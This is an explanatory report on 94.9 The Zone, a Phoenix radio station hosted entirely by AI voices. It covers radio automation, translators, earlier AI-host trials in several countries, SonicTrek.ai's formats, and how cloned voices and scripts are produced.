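# 94.9 The Zone in Phoenix: a radio station hosted entirely by AI voices

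## How a US music station is hosted and broadcast

On 15 January 2026, Zelus Media Group, a company with several radio stations in Phoenix, Arizona, started a music station there called 94.9 The Zone. All four of its presenters are AI hosts. Software generates what they say on air, using the voices of four real radio presenters who licensed them to the supplier, SonicTrek.ai. The trade press treated this as a first, for example in Radio Ink's *Phoenix Station Launches US Radio’s First All-AI On-Air Lineup*.

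Much of what an AI-hosted station needs was in place before anyone could copy a voice convincingly. Software played the songs, and some stations had no hosts. At other stations, many hosts recorded their talk in advance, often for cities they did not live in.

### What the host does

A music station fills most of an hour with songs and advertisements. The host talks between them in short breaks, perhaps four an hour. In a break, the host may name the song that just ended (a backsell) or introduce the next one (a frontsell), name the station, and mention something local, such as rain by evening, a closed freeway lane, or a street festival on Saturday. Some breaks last only a few seconds and run over the opening bars of the next song. According to a Macmillan textbook on the media, managers in the early 1960s were already asking disc jockeys to talk over the beginnings and ends of records so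 that listeners would not switch stations during a silence.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* defines announcers as people who speak or read from scripts, and who may queue music, give the artist or title, identify the station or interview guests. The bureau's career guide, *Announcers and DJs*, lists more duties, many of which listeners never hear. Radio hosts research their topics, take requests, run contests and appear at charity events. At many stations they also do much of the work of editors and technicians. They normally write their own material too, so a copied voice replaces only part of a host, and a person or other software still has to write the words.

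### The clock and the playback system

Managers plan each hour in advance, so hosts have less control over it than they seem to. The plan, called a clock, sets what airs at each point, such as a current hit, an older song or, at twenty past, advertisements. *Understanding Format Clocks*, a guide from the radio software maker TuneTracker Systems, describes a typical mainstream hour of 12 songs: four "power currents" (the biggest hits of the moment), three lesser current songs, two "recurrents" (hits slightly past their peak) and three older songs. Scheduling software then fills each slot with a song from the matching category. A manager who wants the station to sound younger raises the share of current songs without changing the library.

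A playback system stores the songs, advertisements and imaging (the recorded slogans and sound effects that identify a station) as audio files. It plays them in the order of the list, starting each as the one before it fades. When a live host is in the studio, the list includes gaps for the host to speak. Otherwise, a recorded break fills each gap, and the system can run all night with nobody in the building. The system plays the break the same way whether a person recorded it or a voice model, which is software adapted to one person's voice, generated it.

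### Fewer people at the microphone

In voicetracking, a host records all the spoken breaks for a shift in advance, and the playback system plays each one between the right songs. When done well, the result sounds live. The host does not have to sit through the music, so a four-hour shift may take less than an hour to record, which leaves time to record another for a station somewhere else.

The best recent figures on the practice come from *9 Key Takeaways for On-Air Talent In 2024* (2024), a survey of 489 working radio hosts and producers by the consultancy Jacobs Media. A third of the hosts mainly voicetracked, while 61% still did their shows live from the station's studio. The share who mainly voicetracked was higher in smaller markets, at 37% outside the top 50 compared with 23% in the 20 largest. Half the hosts who answered supplied a single station, but one in ten supplied six or more,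 and the average was 2.9. These figures are approximate because Jacobs Media found its respondents through mailing lists and word of mouth and did not weight the answers.

The survey also hints that overnight shifts lost their live hosts first. Of the hosts surveyed, 24% had started out on overnights, but only 1% worked them in 2024. Promotion explains part of that gap, since the average respondent was 50 and few people stay on the night shift by choice. But other hosts should have replaced them, and almost nobody in the sample had. The sample included few people under 35, so it would miss some of these replacements, though probably not most.

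Syndication goes further than voicetracking, because a show from one city airs on stations in many others. Zelus used syndication a few months before The Zone. When morning host Maddie Reis left its pop station Hot 97.5 in August 2025, the company filled her slot with a show from Seattle, as Venta (2025) reported in *Hot 97.5 Phoenix Adds Brooke & Jeffrey*.

A station can also take its whole day of programming from a network. Westwood One's *Wegener music format clock* (2021) is the hourly plan for a round-the-clock classic hip-hop format. At set points the network sends a control signal, and the local playback system plays the matching item. Separate signals trigger a block of local advertisements, a ten-second recorded slogan at the end of that block, three seconds of the station's name, and the legally required identification. The local station has 12 minutes an hour to sell, and the rest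 comes from the network and is the same in every city.

Jockless stations play music, imaging and advertisements and have no hosts. One example is KOAI in Phoenix, an oldies station called The Wow Factor, which has been jockless throughout its history. The radio columnist Sean Ross wrote in *First Listen* (2026) that it became a favourite with his readers, although some of them would have liked it to have hosts. The Zone took over one of the two frequencies that carried KOAI, so its AI hosts did not replace any human hosts there.

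US radio stations employed 13,710 announcers and disc jockeys in May 2024, about a quarter of their workforce, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Broadcasting BLS statistics on Radio Day* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses stations, lists 15,666 full-power AM and FM stations in its *Broadcast Station Totals as of June 30, 2026* (2026). That is about seven announcers for every eight stations, each of which may have 168 hours a week to fill. The comparison is loose because the job count leaves out the networks, where many syndicated hosts work, and the station count includes noncommercial stations, some of which rely on volunteers, but a full roster of paid live hosts is clearly not the norm.

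The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of broadcast announcers and radio disc jockeys, including those who work outside radio stations, to fall from 21,800 in 2025 to 20,200 in 2035. It cites continuing consolidation among station owners and the possibility that more stations will run without live DJs or with AI ones. Owners' finances probably matter more in the short run. In June 2026 iHeartMedia, the largest US radio company, laid off programming staff across the country as part of a $150 million cost-cutting drive (Coats, 2026, *iHeartMedia Layoffs Hit Programming Hard in Cost-Cutting Push*). Cumulus, another large owner, cut on-air staff that November, a few weeks after it came out of bankruptcy (Coats, 2026, *Cumulus Dumps Talent Nationwide Weeks After Bankruptcy Exit*).

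In the annual Jacobs Media poll that Radio World's *Techsurvey 2026* covers, 60% of respondents gave particular DJs, hosts or shows as a reason to listen, while 53% gave music. Hosts have ranked ahead of music since 2019. People who complete a long survey about radio presumably like its hosts more than the average listener does, and the poll doesn't separate popular morning shows from voicetracked evening shifts. Even so, a good part of the audience values hosts, and owners have been cutting them. AI hosts are one way to bring back talk without paying anyone to work the shift.

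### A new station without a new full-power licence

An owner who wants another station on a crowded FM dial would ordinarily have to buy one, but combining a digital signal with a small transmitter is cheaper.

An FM station with digital equipment can carry extra programmes inside its own signal. The second programme is called an HD2 subchannel, and only HD Radio receivers pick it up. For years few people had one, so stations turned to translators, as the Broadcast Law Blog's *FM translators for HD signals* explains. A translator is a low-power FM transmitter that repeats another station's signal on a different frequency. The FCC created the service in 1970 for places where distance or a mountain spoils reception. Under the rules Skall describes in *An Overview of the FM Translator Rules*, a translator may use at most 250 watts and may not carry its own programmes, apart from emergency warnings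 and up to 30 seconds an hour of fund-raising. In nearly all cases it must also go off the air when the station it repeats does.

A translator may, however, repeat an HD2 subchannel, which lets any ordinary car radio within range receive what sounds like a new FM station. In 2010, FCC staff confirmed that this is allowed when they rejected an objection to one such arrangement. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2010) noted that the decision also helps owners who have reached the federal cap on how many stations one company may own in a market. An owner at a cap of four FM stations could use a translator to add a fifth, weaker signal. The subchannel must be the owner's own, because programming a competitor's HD2 channel counts towards the cap. In Radio World's *The HD Studio-Transmitter Link*, an engineer in Keene, New Hampshire, describes feeding two 250-watt translators from the HD2 and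 HD3 subchannels of a single station, and considers the result effectively two low-power FM stations.

Many owners have done the same. The FCC counted 8,846 translators and boosters in June 2026 (boosters repeat a station on the same frequency). Their number rose 36% in the ten years to December 2025, according to figures in Radio World's *Here's How FCC Station Totals Have Changed in 10 Years*. An analysis in Radio World attributed a similar ten-year rise partly to HD subchannels and partly to AM stations that wanted an FM outlet.

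The owner needs a licence for the translator, and the FCC accepts applications for new ones only during set periods, so many owners have bought existing translators instead. Costs vary widely. Radio World's *Uses of FM Translators Morph Quickly* reports that Vermont Public Radio budgeted about $25,000 for each translator it added, but that figure is old, and AM owners later added to demand. Once the transmitter is running, the owner can change format without new hardware or permission by feeding a different programme into the subchannel. If the owner wants the translator to repeat another of the company's stations instead, a notice to the FCC is enough, Skall writes.

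Trying an unusual idea on a small signal is also less risky, because failure there loses the company only a small audience, while failure on its main FM station could cost it a large part of its advertising income. A 250-watt signal covers only part of a large city. The translator that carries The Zone reaches some of downtown Phoenix, Scottsdale and the eastern suburbs, according to Venta (2026), in *94.9 The Zone Brings Adult Alternative To Phoenix*. Owners have tended to use such signals for programmes that would not make enough money on a big transmitter. Radio World's *HD Radio and the Case for ROI* mentions niche formats, foreign-language broadcasts and oldies for baby boomers.

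### Triple A and its hosts

The Zone's format is adult album alternative, or Triple A, a rock-based format for adults with a much wider song library than a hit station's and a lot of talk about the music. The format grew out of album rock radio, whose disc jockeys played both album tracks and well-known singles, and it still mixes decades freely. Ross heard The Zone follow Neil Young's "Heart of Gold", a 1972 hit, with Tame Impala's "Dracula", released in 2025, and follow Sam Smith with the Clash.

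Listeners to a hit station already know nearly every song, so a host can get by on the title, the time and the weather. Triple A listeners regularly hear something unfamiliar, or two records made half a century apart, and the host has to make the sequence sound like somebody's choice by explaining who the new band is, what to listen for, or why one song belongs after the other. Ross describes the format as "so heavily dependent on what hosts want to tell you about the music". Doing this well takes knowledge and some opinions, which makes it harder to try out an AI host in Triple A than in a format where the host mostly reads out titles. The timing was also awkward because, by Ross's account, many Triple A stations were doing well by stressing that people, not algorithms, chose their songs.

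## AI hosts on radio from 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, stations in the United States, Switzerland, Germany, Poland and Australia put AI hosts on the air. Most of these hosts covered only part of the schedule, and two of the trials lasted a week or less.

### RadioGPT and AI Ashley

In February 2023, the Ohio software company Futuri announced RadioGPT, a product meant to write and speak a radio host's material. According to Futuri (2023), a program called TopicPulse scans social media and more than 250,000 other sources to find what people in a town are discussing. The language model GPT-3 turns those subjects into a script, and a synthetic voice reads it. A station could use a ready-made voice or one trained on its own presenter, for a single shift or all day. A station could therefore, in principle, have had an all-AI lineup almost three years before The Zone.

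Fortune (2023) reported that Couleur 3, a Swiss station, broadcast for one day that April with cloned voices of five of its presenters and reminded listeners every 20 minutes that they were hearing AI. The station's head, Antoine Multone, thought Couleur 3 could get away with it because it was already known for being provocative.

The first American test of RadioGPT lasted longer. On 13 June 2023 Alpha Media, which had more than 200 US stations, introduced "AI Ashley" at Live 95.5 (KBFF), a hit-music station in Portland, Oregon. The voice was copied from Ashley Elzinga, who hosted from 10 am to 3 pm. Alpha Media (2023) wrongly called Live 95.5 the first station in the world with an AI DJ. In 2011, KROV in San Antonio, Texas, had put a talking virtual assistant called Denise on its HD2 subchannel from 1 to 4 pm, according to Radio World. NBC Chicago's *Texas Radio Station Hires Robot DJ* reported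 that the software cost $200 and needed a human scriptwriter. Venta (2025), in *Dominique Garcia Joins Townsquare Midland/Odessa As Director Of Content*, thought Denise worked much like the AI hosts of the 2020s.

Elzinga voicetracked the Portland shift from northern Michigan, where she hosted a morning show, and she was also on at night in Seattle, according to *Live 95.5 Launches RadioGPT In Middays With AI Version Of Ashley Z* (Venta, 2023). Dylan Salisbury, the Portland station's content director, told the consultant Fred Jacobs (2023) that the Michigan job had made her less available for quick updates. If there was news about Taylor Swift, for example, the station could now produce a break in Elzinga's voice without waiting for her.

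The AI copy of Elzinga had a small part on air. When Ross listened on 21 June, two of the four breaks he heard were labelled as AI Ashley's and two were Elzinga's own. On 1 August, he wrote in *Fresh Listen*, none of the four were labelled as AI. Salisbury told Radio World that month that the station used the copy when Elzinga's internet failed, when she was on holiday, or when it had an urgent local item.

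It didn't save much work either. Salisbury wrote every line, generated the audio, regenerated it to fix mispronunciations and odd stresses, edited the result and loaded it into the playback system. A five-hour show could take nearly two hours to make, no faster than a practised host can voicetrack one. RadioGPT could write the breaks itself, but Salisbury found that its information about artists was usually a year or two old. Alpha had not yet added TopicPulse, the part of the product that was supposed to keep it current.

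Most of the objections were about jobs and pay. One reader of the Jacobs interview argued that Elzinga had taken a full-time job elsewhere and that the station had used a synthetic voice instead of hiring a replacement. Another asked what Alpha was paying Elzinga. Phil Becker, Alpha's head of content, answered the general complaint by saying that radio had cut its programming salaries 20 years earlier and that AI would help with content more than with costs. *Radio broadcasters sound off on artificial intelligence* (Preston, Schaeffer and Dobuski, 2023) reports that the San Diego host Cory Dylan, at a radio conference in Dallas that August, worried that presenters' contracts did not protect their voices.

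Comments on social media were mostly hostile. Becker attributed this to an echo chamber and told Radio World that ratings for Elzinga's time slot had reached an 18-month high, but he admitted that one ratings period was not enough to draw conclusions from. The station's overall share was 3.0 in both June and July, 15th in the market. Most of the midday breaks were still Elzinga's own recordings, so the higher ratings for her slot are very weak evidence of how well the AI copy of her voice performed.

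In spring 2025 Live 95.5 gave the midday shift to a new human host, Tamara Dhia. Barrett Media's *Why Saying Goodbye to AI Ashley Is a Massive Win for Radio* (2025) celebrated this as a victory for presenters and guessed that listeners or local advertisers had tired of AI Ashley, but gave no evidence for either. It was also a smaller victory than the column suggests, because a person had already been recording most of the shift. Elzinga moved to weekends, and the station's website promised occasional appearances by AI Ashley. Becker told Jacobs Media's blog, in *What Is It With Female Robot DJs*, that Alpha was deciding how to use AI Ashley next.

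In November 2023, Futuri relaunched RadioGPT as AudioAI, which used several language models instead of one and offered a choice of voices from outside suppliers such as ElevenLabs (Futuri, 2023). SonicTrek.ai, The Zone's supplier, later used Futuri's technology in its formats.

### Small American stations

Other US stations tried the same software with less publicity. WHLF, a soft-pop station in South Boston, Virginia, replaced its live morning show with an AI host called Nicole in 2023. Ross reported in March 2024 that the station's owner, Tom Birch, said he had seen no complaints and no drop in streaming after six months of adjustments. Nicole had about six breaks an hour, mostly a greeting and a promise of more music, with some weather, and this limited role may explain the lack of complaints.

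KFMW, a rock station in Waterloo, Iowa, joked about its AI host, Tori, with lines such as "your favorite fake DJ". It ran Tori overnight, then moved the show to weekend mornings. Tori also gave facts and background about the songs, which was more ambitious than anything Ross heard on WHLF. GHQ, a student-run station at the University of Florida, planned a smaller role for an AI voice called Q, which would read hourly updates on weather, events and news from material that staff and students supplied, according to the university's *UFCJC and Futuri Partner to Implement AI-Driven Technology*.

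### Germany and Poland

The German station Absolut Radio AI began as an online stream in July 2023, according to ICQ Podcast's *AI Presenter Experiment Pulled From Polish Radio Station After One-Week* (2024). Its AI host, kAI, presented 24 hours a day under human management, and a second AI presenter joined in August 2024. That October, the Bavarian media regulator approved the station for national digital broadcasting, according to WorldDAB's *BLM approves Germany's first AI radio station* (2024). The station's name made its use of AI clear to listeners, and its launch did not displace human presenters from an existing station.

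On 22 October 2024, OFF Radio Kraków, a digital and online channel of the Polish public broadcaster Radio Kraków, relaunched with three AI hosts. It described itself as the first Polish station created almost entirely by AI. Journalists wrote descriptions of three invented young people, including Emi, a 20-year-old journalism student, and Kuba, a 22-year-old acoustic engineering student, and software generated a face and a voice for each. None of the hosts copied a real presenter. According to Radio Kraków, each host had two hours every weekday and a weekly music show. Journalists drafted the hosts' words with AI tools and checked them before software turned them into speech. The station promised to label everything it made this way and to stop after three months at the latest.

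On its first day, the channel broadcast an "interview" between an AI host and a synthetic version of Wisława Szymborska, the Nobel Prize-winning poet who died in 2012, with permission from the foundation in her name. Notes from Poland's *Polish broadcaster shuts down AI-run radio station after a week following backlash* (2024) includes a post by someone who shared a clip and complained that nothing marked the words as AI-generated. The station maintained that it had labelled its material clearly.

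The larger dispute was over the presenters who had left. Mateusz Demski, a film critic who until recently had hosted a show on the channel, published an open letter against replacing employees with AI, and more than 23,000 people signed a petition to end the experiment, according to ABC News' *Polish radio station abandons use of AI 'presenters' following outcry*. The station's editor, Marcin Pulit, denied that anyone had lost work because of AI. In Radio Kraków's *Oświadczenie Redaktora Naczelnego Radia Kraków*, Pulit wrote that the channel had always been mostly automated music, with a two-hour live slot and some weekly specialist shows, most of them presented by outside contributors. He said the contributors' contracts ended in August because the audience was close to zero and much of the output duplicated the broadcaster's other channels. By his account, the AI project came up later as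 something to do during the transition.

Both sides could be right about the facts. The station may have dropped its contributors for other reasons, but soon afterwards it filled airtime with AI hosts instead of hiring people, which was the precedent Demski feared. Radio Kraków ended the experiment on 28 October, after less than a week on air. Pulit wrote in *Czego dowiedzieliśmy się o AI i nas samych* that it had already produced so many observations and opinions that continuing was pointless. The channel went back to playing mainly music. By then it had also dropped a plan for a synthetic interview with the statesman Józef Piłsudski on Poland's Independence Day.

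### Thy in Sydney

By contrast, CADA, a Sydney hip-hop and pop station, did not disclose that one of its hosts was AI. From November 2024 its owner, ARN, ran an AI host called Thy on weekdays from 11 am to 3 pm, according to Media Confidential's *Sydney Station Confirms Use of AI Radio Personality* (2025). ARN copied the voice of an employee in its finance team using software from ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs says that the employee consented and that the voice was ready within an hour of uploading the samples. Software also generated the words Thy spoke. The show's web page showed a photograph of a young woman and did not mention AI.

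In April 2025 the journalist Stephanie Coombes followed up a tip. Her article in The Carpet, *Meet Thy*, lists details missing for the host, including a surname, a biography, a social media account and any announcement that CADA had hired her. Coombes then went through archived shows and found the phrase "old school" before a Beyoncé song one day and a David Guetta song the next. The two recordings sounded identical when she overlaid them. The *Australian Financial Review* took up the story and got ARN to confirm it, according to Coombes's article *Radio’s Most Cynical AI Experiment Just Got Exposed*, also in The Carpet.

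ARN told radioinfo that it had been testing AI audio tools and that the trial had "reinforced the unique value that personalities bring". Staff were uneasy because dozens of their colleagues had recently lost their jobs. Critics also objected to the choice of character. Coombes had looked through the presenters on nine ARN stations and found that Thy was the only one who was visibly not white. Teresa Lim, an Asian-Australian voice actor, called the project offensive.

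Coombes found that Thy hardly spoke. In the shows she checked, a "rather mechanical-sounding" voice announced the coming songs shortly before the hour, without giving a name, and for the most recent fortnight she found no host at all. Few listeners would examine a voice they heard so rarely, so the fact that the secret lasted about six months doesn't show that the voice was convincing.

ARN kept the host. In a ratings survey that finished before the news broke, CADA had its second-best result ever in Sydney, according to WorldDAB's *CADA tops DAB+ listening in Sydney* (2025). By November 2025 its audience there had grown to 151,000, and WorldDAB's *New heights for CADA in Sydney* (2025) mentions increased listening in the hours Thy hosted, which by then included mornings and afternoons. The figures suggest that the news did the station no lasting harm with its audience, but they don't show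 that listeners liked the host, since people may have come for the songs.

### American stations with only AI hosts

The clearest US case before The Zone came from the same supplier, SonicTrek.ai. On 15 October 2025 the company introduced Phoebe.FM, an alternative-rock stream whose only host was an AI character called Phoebe. That day Ross heard an hour of it, presented as "KPBE", a fictional station in Washington, DC. Phoebe joked about the music, gave the local weather and read a community calendar, and the station played a recorded slogan describing itself as "powered by AI". Dennis Constantine, who designed the format, later became one of the four voices on The Zone.

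In a comment under Ross's column, SonicTrek.ai's founder, Jimmy Risk, called Phoebe the first fully AI-generated, round-the-clock radio platform in the world and dated the idea to mid-2024. Absolut Radio AI was streaming a year before that, so the claim to be first in the world looks wrong. It is unclear how much of Phoebe the public could hear in October 2025, because another reader complained that the website offered only a demo. Phoebe was a stream with no FM signal of its own.

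Several other American stations used the label "AI" for something other than hosts. Hit Radio AI, programmer Dave Solomon's project, played AI-generated songs, starting with about 400, as Ross reported. Radio World's *This Hit Music Radio Station Is Fully AI-Generated* describes a mixture of AI and traditional production, so it is unclear whether the station's voices were AI. Front Range Country 103.1 in Denver, which like The Zone was an HD2 subchannel on a translator, used AI for scheduling, music selection and mixing, but its voices were human, according to Radio World's *Inside Audacy’s AI-Driven Station in Denver*. In February 2024 Cumulus started two HD-only stations in Nashville on software from the same supplier, Super Hi-Fi. The blog tenwatts counts them as forerunners of AI radio, but the announcement it quotes is about the operating system and does not mention AI hosts. Small streams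 come and go without press coverage, so there may have been others.

### What broadcasters had learned by autumn 2025

Getting consent from the owner of a voice proved fairly easy. Preston and colleagues reported that Elzinga agreed to have her voice copied, said she was paid for it, and had been assured that no AI company would own it. But there was no standard price or contract, so hosts and their agents had to negotiate each deal. Consent also did not help the presenters who might otherwise have had the shift, who had the most reason to object.

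The case for telling listeners was stronger, though disclosure had limits too. Jacobs Media concluded from its audience research that full disclosure was essential. Couleur 3's head drew the same lesson a year after the Swiss trial, saying in the Reuters Institute's *The day AI clones took over a Swiss radio station* that the station announces any use of AI that listeners can hear. But listeners may not understand a label. Salisbury required every synthetic break to include the name "AI Ashley", yet Fred Jacobs suspected that most of the audience had no idea what was going on. OFF Radio Kraków was open about using AI and still faced anger, which was mainly about work.

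After the Thy affair, Australia's revised commercial radio code required stations to tell listeners when a synthetic voice hosts a regular programme or a news broadcast, according to *AI disclosure required under new commercial radio rules* (2026), from the country's broadcasting regulator, ACMA. The rule took effect on 1 July 2026. It exempts streaming services, advertisements, and weather and traffic reports, according to AAP's *Artificial announcers to be outed in radio rule refresh*.

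Ross's reviews of several of these hosts suggest that sound quality improved. In June 2023 he noticed that AI Ashley paused oddly in the middle of a phone number and sounded stilted in the second half of a break, as if a speaker had forgotten to breathe. The longer breaks he heard in 2024 reminded him of an awkward school book report. In October 2025 he found Phoebe more fluid, with jokes that were "sometimes funny, sometimes random". Ross listened for only about an hour at a time and usually knew which voice was artificial. He acknowledged in 2023 that his expectations might have affected what he heard. He had also come to think that an AI host worked best as an openly artificial comic character, which was how KFMW used Tori and SonicTrek.ai used Phoebe.

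## SonicTrek.ai and how an AI-hosted format is made

Jimmy Risk, the founder of SonicTrek.ai, wrote under Ross's review of Phoebe that he started in 2021 with a model for stations without hosts and turned to AI in mid-2024. He got the technology from Futuri and hired well-known radio people as executives. Joel Denver, the chief executive, had been a disc jockey and programmer before he founded the trade site AllAccess.com. In BRANDwidth on Demand's podcast interview *AI Won't Kill Radio. Indecision Might*, Denver recalls that Risk got in touch, asked for copies of some emails after wrecking a computer, and offered him a job about a week later. Mike Agovino, the chief revenue officer, had co-founded the audio technology company Triton Digital.

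### Four formats and their programmers

SonicTrek.ai launched publicly on 15 October 2025 with four formats. Each supplies a station's songs, imaging and host around the clock, and software adapts the talk to the station's city. The company calls this "AI-infused". According to Radio Ink, the label means that people choose the music, the imaging style and the format's structure, and AI systems carry out those decisions.

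The programmers' reputations were a large part of the pitch. Venta's (2025) *Joel Denver & Mike Agovino Launch AI-Driven Syndication Company* reports that Dennis Constantine had built the Triple A station KBCO in Colorado, and that Lee Abrams had developed the "Superstars" album-rock format in the 1970s and run programming at XM satellite radio when it started. Charlie Cook came from the country stations at Cumulus, and Brian Kelly from the hit stations at Audacy, another large owner. Denver and Radio Online's *SonicTrek.ai, IBA Host Webinar on AI Radio Formats* names the hosts below.

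| Format | Music | Programmer | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoebe | Alternative, aimed mainly at women | Dennis Constantine | Phoebe, an invented character |
| Starship | Classic rock, including lesser-known album tracks | Lee Abrams, with Constantine | Paul Jackson, under another name |
| MyCountry | Country | Charlie Cook | Suzanne Alexander |
| Cool Classics | Classic hits | Brian Kelly | Randi West |

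Jackson goes by another name because the company thought his nickname, Jax, was too close to the name of the Jack FM stations. The Zone's Triple A format became the company's fifth in January 2026, and Venta (2026) counts a seventh that October in *Rob Wagman Joins SonicTrek To Launch 'Manna' Christian Format*.

Futuri supplies AudioAI, formerly RadioGPT, and TopicPulse, which finds local subjects. SonicTrek.ai adds music, characters and programmers. In Portland, Dylan Salisbury had to write, generate and load AI Ashley's breaks at the station. Ross understood SonicTrek.ai's version to be close to turnkey, with no need for a creative team at each station.

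### What a station buys

SonicTrek.ai is aimed at owners who have more signals than they can afford to staff. Denver wants to turn "rate getter" stations, which owners mostly use for extra advertising spots, into stations that make a profit themselves. He thinks they lose listeners because they play the same 200 tested songs as everyone else, with nothing local in between. He proposes a somewhat longer playlist, adjusted to each market, and talk about local concerts, weather and events. Daniel Anstandig, Futuri's chief executive, makes a similar case in the Reuters Institute's *Is it possible to build a local radio station powered by AI?* He says fewer than 30% of North American stations have more than four hours of live, local, human-hosted programming.

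By August 2026 the company had two products, according to Force Family Office's *SonicTrek AI*, a notice for an investor briefing. Stations can license a complete format, or keep their existing one and use a service called Media Pilot to buy AI-generated local content for one part of the day. The notice promises local programming "at a fraction of the cost", but neither it nor the launch announcement gives prices. Suppliers of syndicated programmes usually charge stations cash, keep some of the advertising time to sell themselves, or do both. The arrangement Zelus agreed to for The Zone is not public, so nobody outside the two companies can work out whether the station is cheaper to run than a voicetracked one. Futuri's *Engage listeners with live and local content 24/7*, the current sales page for AudioAI, advertises $123,000 in new annual revenue per station but does not show how the company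 calculated that figure.

Risk wrote that the purpose was never to replace people. A reader, Zeb Norris, replied that the company would certainly not turn away a station that wanted to replace its staff. Denver answers the same worry by saying that many of the stations he has in mind have almost no staff left. That fits the frequency The Zone took over, which had no DJs, but a round-the-clock format could just as easily replace hosts at a station that still employs them.

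### Phoebe as a demonstration

American radio already had stations without DJs that were named after a person, such as Jack FM and Alice, and used recorded slogans to give the station a character. Phoebe went further by making the character the host. One line Ross heard was about planning to skip the gym and finding it easier than expected.

Ross's log from launch day lists 15 songs, including INXS's "Need You Tonight", Dire Straits' "Walk of Life" and Twenty One Pilots' "Stressed Out". A typical mainstream hour has about 12, so the demonstration probably carried few or no advertisements. Ross also heard no breaks built on a news item or a new scientific study. In 2024, such breaks had reminded him of a school book report, and he noted that he heard nothing like that this time because there were none. Some of the improvement he noticed in Phoebe may therefore have come from easier topics.

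### Recording and copying a voice

A supplier starts with recordings of the presenter. Denver says real people's voices went into the system and his team spent 15 or 16 months getting them right, using its own tools and Futuri's. The company's announcements do not describe the recording sessions. According to QZVX's *AI-Powered Radio Revolution or Cash-Grab Exit?* (2025), a hostile blog post, professional actors recorded "voice libraries" in many tones and emotions. That would be normal practice, but the post cites no source.

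A voice model picks up whatever is in the recordings used to make it. If a presenter records only advertisements, the model will make everything sound like an advertisement. Old tapes of the presenter's shows have the right energy, but they often have music under the talk, and stations process their sound heavily before transmitting it. A new session in a quiet studio, with the presenter doing breaks as if on air, avoids these problems.

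Older speech software sounded choppy because it cut recordings into fragments and joined them together. Current systems generate new sound. Speech of reasonable quality takes about 24,000 measurements a second, which is a lot to predict one by one, so many systems compress it first. A program called a neural codec converts each 1/75 of a second of sound into eight code numbers, each chosen from a table of 1,024, and a matching decoder rebuilds the sound from them. The codes form a sequence of symbols, much like written text, so a model similar to those that write text can predict what comes next.

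VALL-E, which Microsoft researchers described in January 2023, works this way. They trained it on 60,000 hours of English speech from about 7,000 people. To copy a new voice, a user supplies a three-second recording, its transcript and the words to be spoken. The software turns the recording into codes, and the model continues the sequence with codes for the new words in the same voice. The decoder then turns these into audio. A 25-second break takes 1,875 time steps of eight codes each, or 15,000 codes.

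Three seconds can be enough because the model has already been trained on most of the ways voices differ, such as pitch, accent and breathiness. The sample only has to show where the new speaker falls within that range. A sample that short can't show how a presenter sounds when amused, or how long he pauses before a band's name. For a voice that will be on air every day, suppliers therefore often collect half an hour or more of speech and train the model further on it, which is called fine-tuning.

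Some newer systems skip the code-by-code prediction. F5-TTS, released in 2024, starts from random noise and reshapes it in steps into a whole stretch of speech that fits both the text and the sample. Both designs involve randomness, so the same sentence comes out slightly differently each time. A producer who dislikes the stress on a word can therefore generate the line again.

The design behind The Zone's voices is not public. In 2023 Futuri offered its own voices and others from ElevenLabs, PlayHT and Resemble AI, and let stations add copies of their own presenters. Futuri names no speech model on its current sales page. In *A Game Changer for Custom Content Creation*, Radio.Cloud also offers stations a choice between a ready-made voice and a copy of a local host, and lists Germany's Absolut Radio AI among the stations running on its software.

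A person can also perform a line and have software change only the voice. Radio World's *Revolution in Radio & Streaming AI* (2025) describes Austin Michael, a production director at the Midwestern radio company NRG Media, who reads advertisements and converts the recordings into other voices, including women's. About ten of the female voices in advertisements on the company's stations at the time were his. This method keeps a human reader's timing, which is the hardest thing to get from text alone, but it would save a music station very little work because somebody still has to perform every line.

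### Music, scripts and local facts

Accounts of who picks SonicTrek.ai's songs differ. TVREV's *The Automation Of Authenticity* says Phoebe's playlists are AI-generated and the stream has no human producer on staff, while the company credits its programmers with the music. Both could be describing the same arrangement, since a programmer can choose every song in the library and let scheduling software make the daily list. QZVX says, again without a source, that SonicTrek.ai uses MusicMaster, a widely used scheduling program. Denver adds that the company looks in each market for the "oh, wow" songs, old local favourites that listeners have not heard for years.

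Once the list exists, a language model can write the talk. Typically, a program assembles instructions for each break, and the model returns a script. For an afternoon break on a Triple A station, the instructions might include the song just played and the next one, a description of the host's character, a forecast of rain after six, a limit of 60 words, and a ban on jokes about the weather if there is a flood warning. In its launch announcement, reprinted in RAMP's *SonicTrek.ai*, SonicTrek.ai promises "dynamic writing" but does not describe the instructions or name the model. Salisbury told Jacobs in 2023 that Futuri's software could either read a supplied script word for word or write its own. A format can mix the two, with people writing the lines that give the host a personality and software writing the forecasts.

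The local facts come from TopicPulse, which Anstandig says can also predict which subjects will trend next. Weather reports use live conditions. Denver's favourite example is that the AI host can start talking about a storm at once and give the federal emergency agency's telephone number, while the talk on a voicetracked station may have been in the system for three to six days.

SonicTrek.ai still relies on people to guide its local content, find presenters and agree terms with them. *Amanda Hensel Joins SonicTrek.AI As MyCountry.fm Content Coordinator* (Venta, 2025) reports that the company hired Hensel in October 2025 to guide the local material on MyCountry. She had edited country music websites for 14 years. RAMP's *SonicTrek.AI Welcomes Cat Thomas* reports that the company also gave Thomas, a programmer, the job of recruiting stations and new AI hosts.

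### Checking and playback

The speech software reads the script in the chosen voice and saves each break as an audio file. Futuri says on its sales page that stations can review the notes for each break, the recorded slogans and the instructions to the software, but it otherwise describes the work as automatic. It is not public whether a person at SonicTrek.ai or Zelus listens to every break before it airs.

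When the Reuters Institute asked how Futuri keeps false information off the air, Anstandig replied that TopicPulse suppresses items that look like spam or lack any basis, and that it shows newsrooms the credible sources behind a topic. But he also said that broadcasters are always ultimately responsible for what they air. At The Zone, the broadcaster is Zelus, which uses a host from one company and software from another. Radio Facts reported that Zelus appointed a human station manager about three months after the launch.

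The finished file has to reach the right gap in the playlist. AudioAI connects directly to several common playback systems, including WideOrbit, Zetta, NexGen and ENCO, and can supply others through a custom web address. The playback system lowers the music under the break. If the host talks over the start of a song, the script's length has to match the introduction so that the break ends before the singing begins. Futuri quotes 30 days to set up a new station. Radio Online's *The Zone Returns to Phoenix as AI-Infused Triple A* calls The Zone's own timeline accelerated.

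### The labour in one day of talk

This example uses illustrative figures, not The Zone's own. Suppose a station has an AI host for 18 hours a day, with four 25-second breaks an hour, spoken at 150 words a minute. Each break has about 62 words, so the host speaks 250 words an hour. Over the day, that comes to 72 breaks, 4,500 words and 30 minutes of speech.

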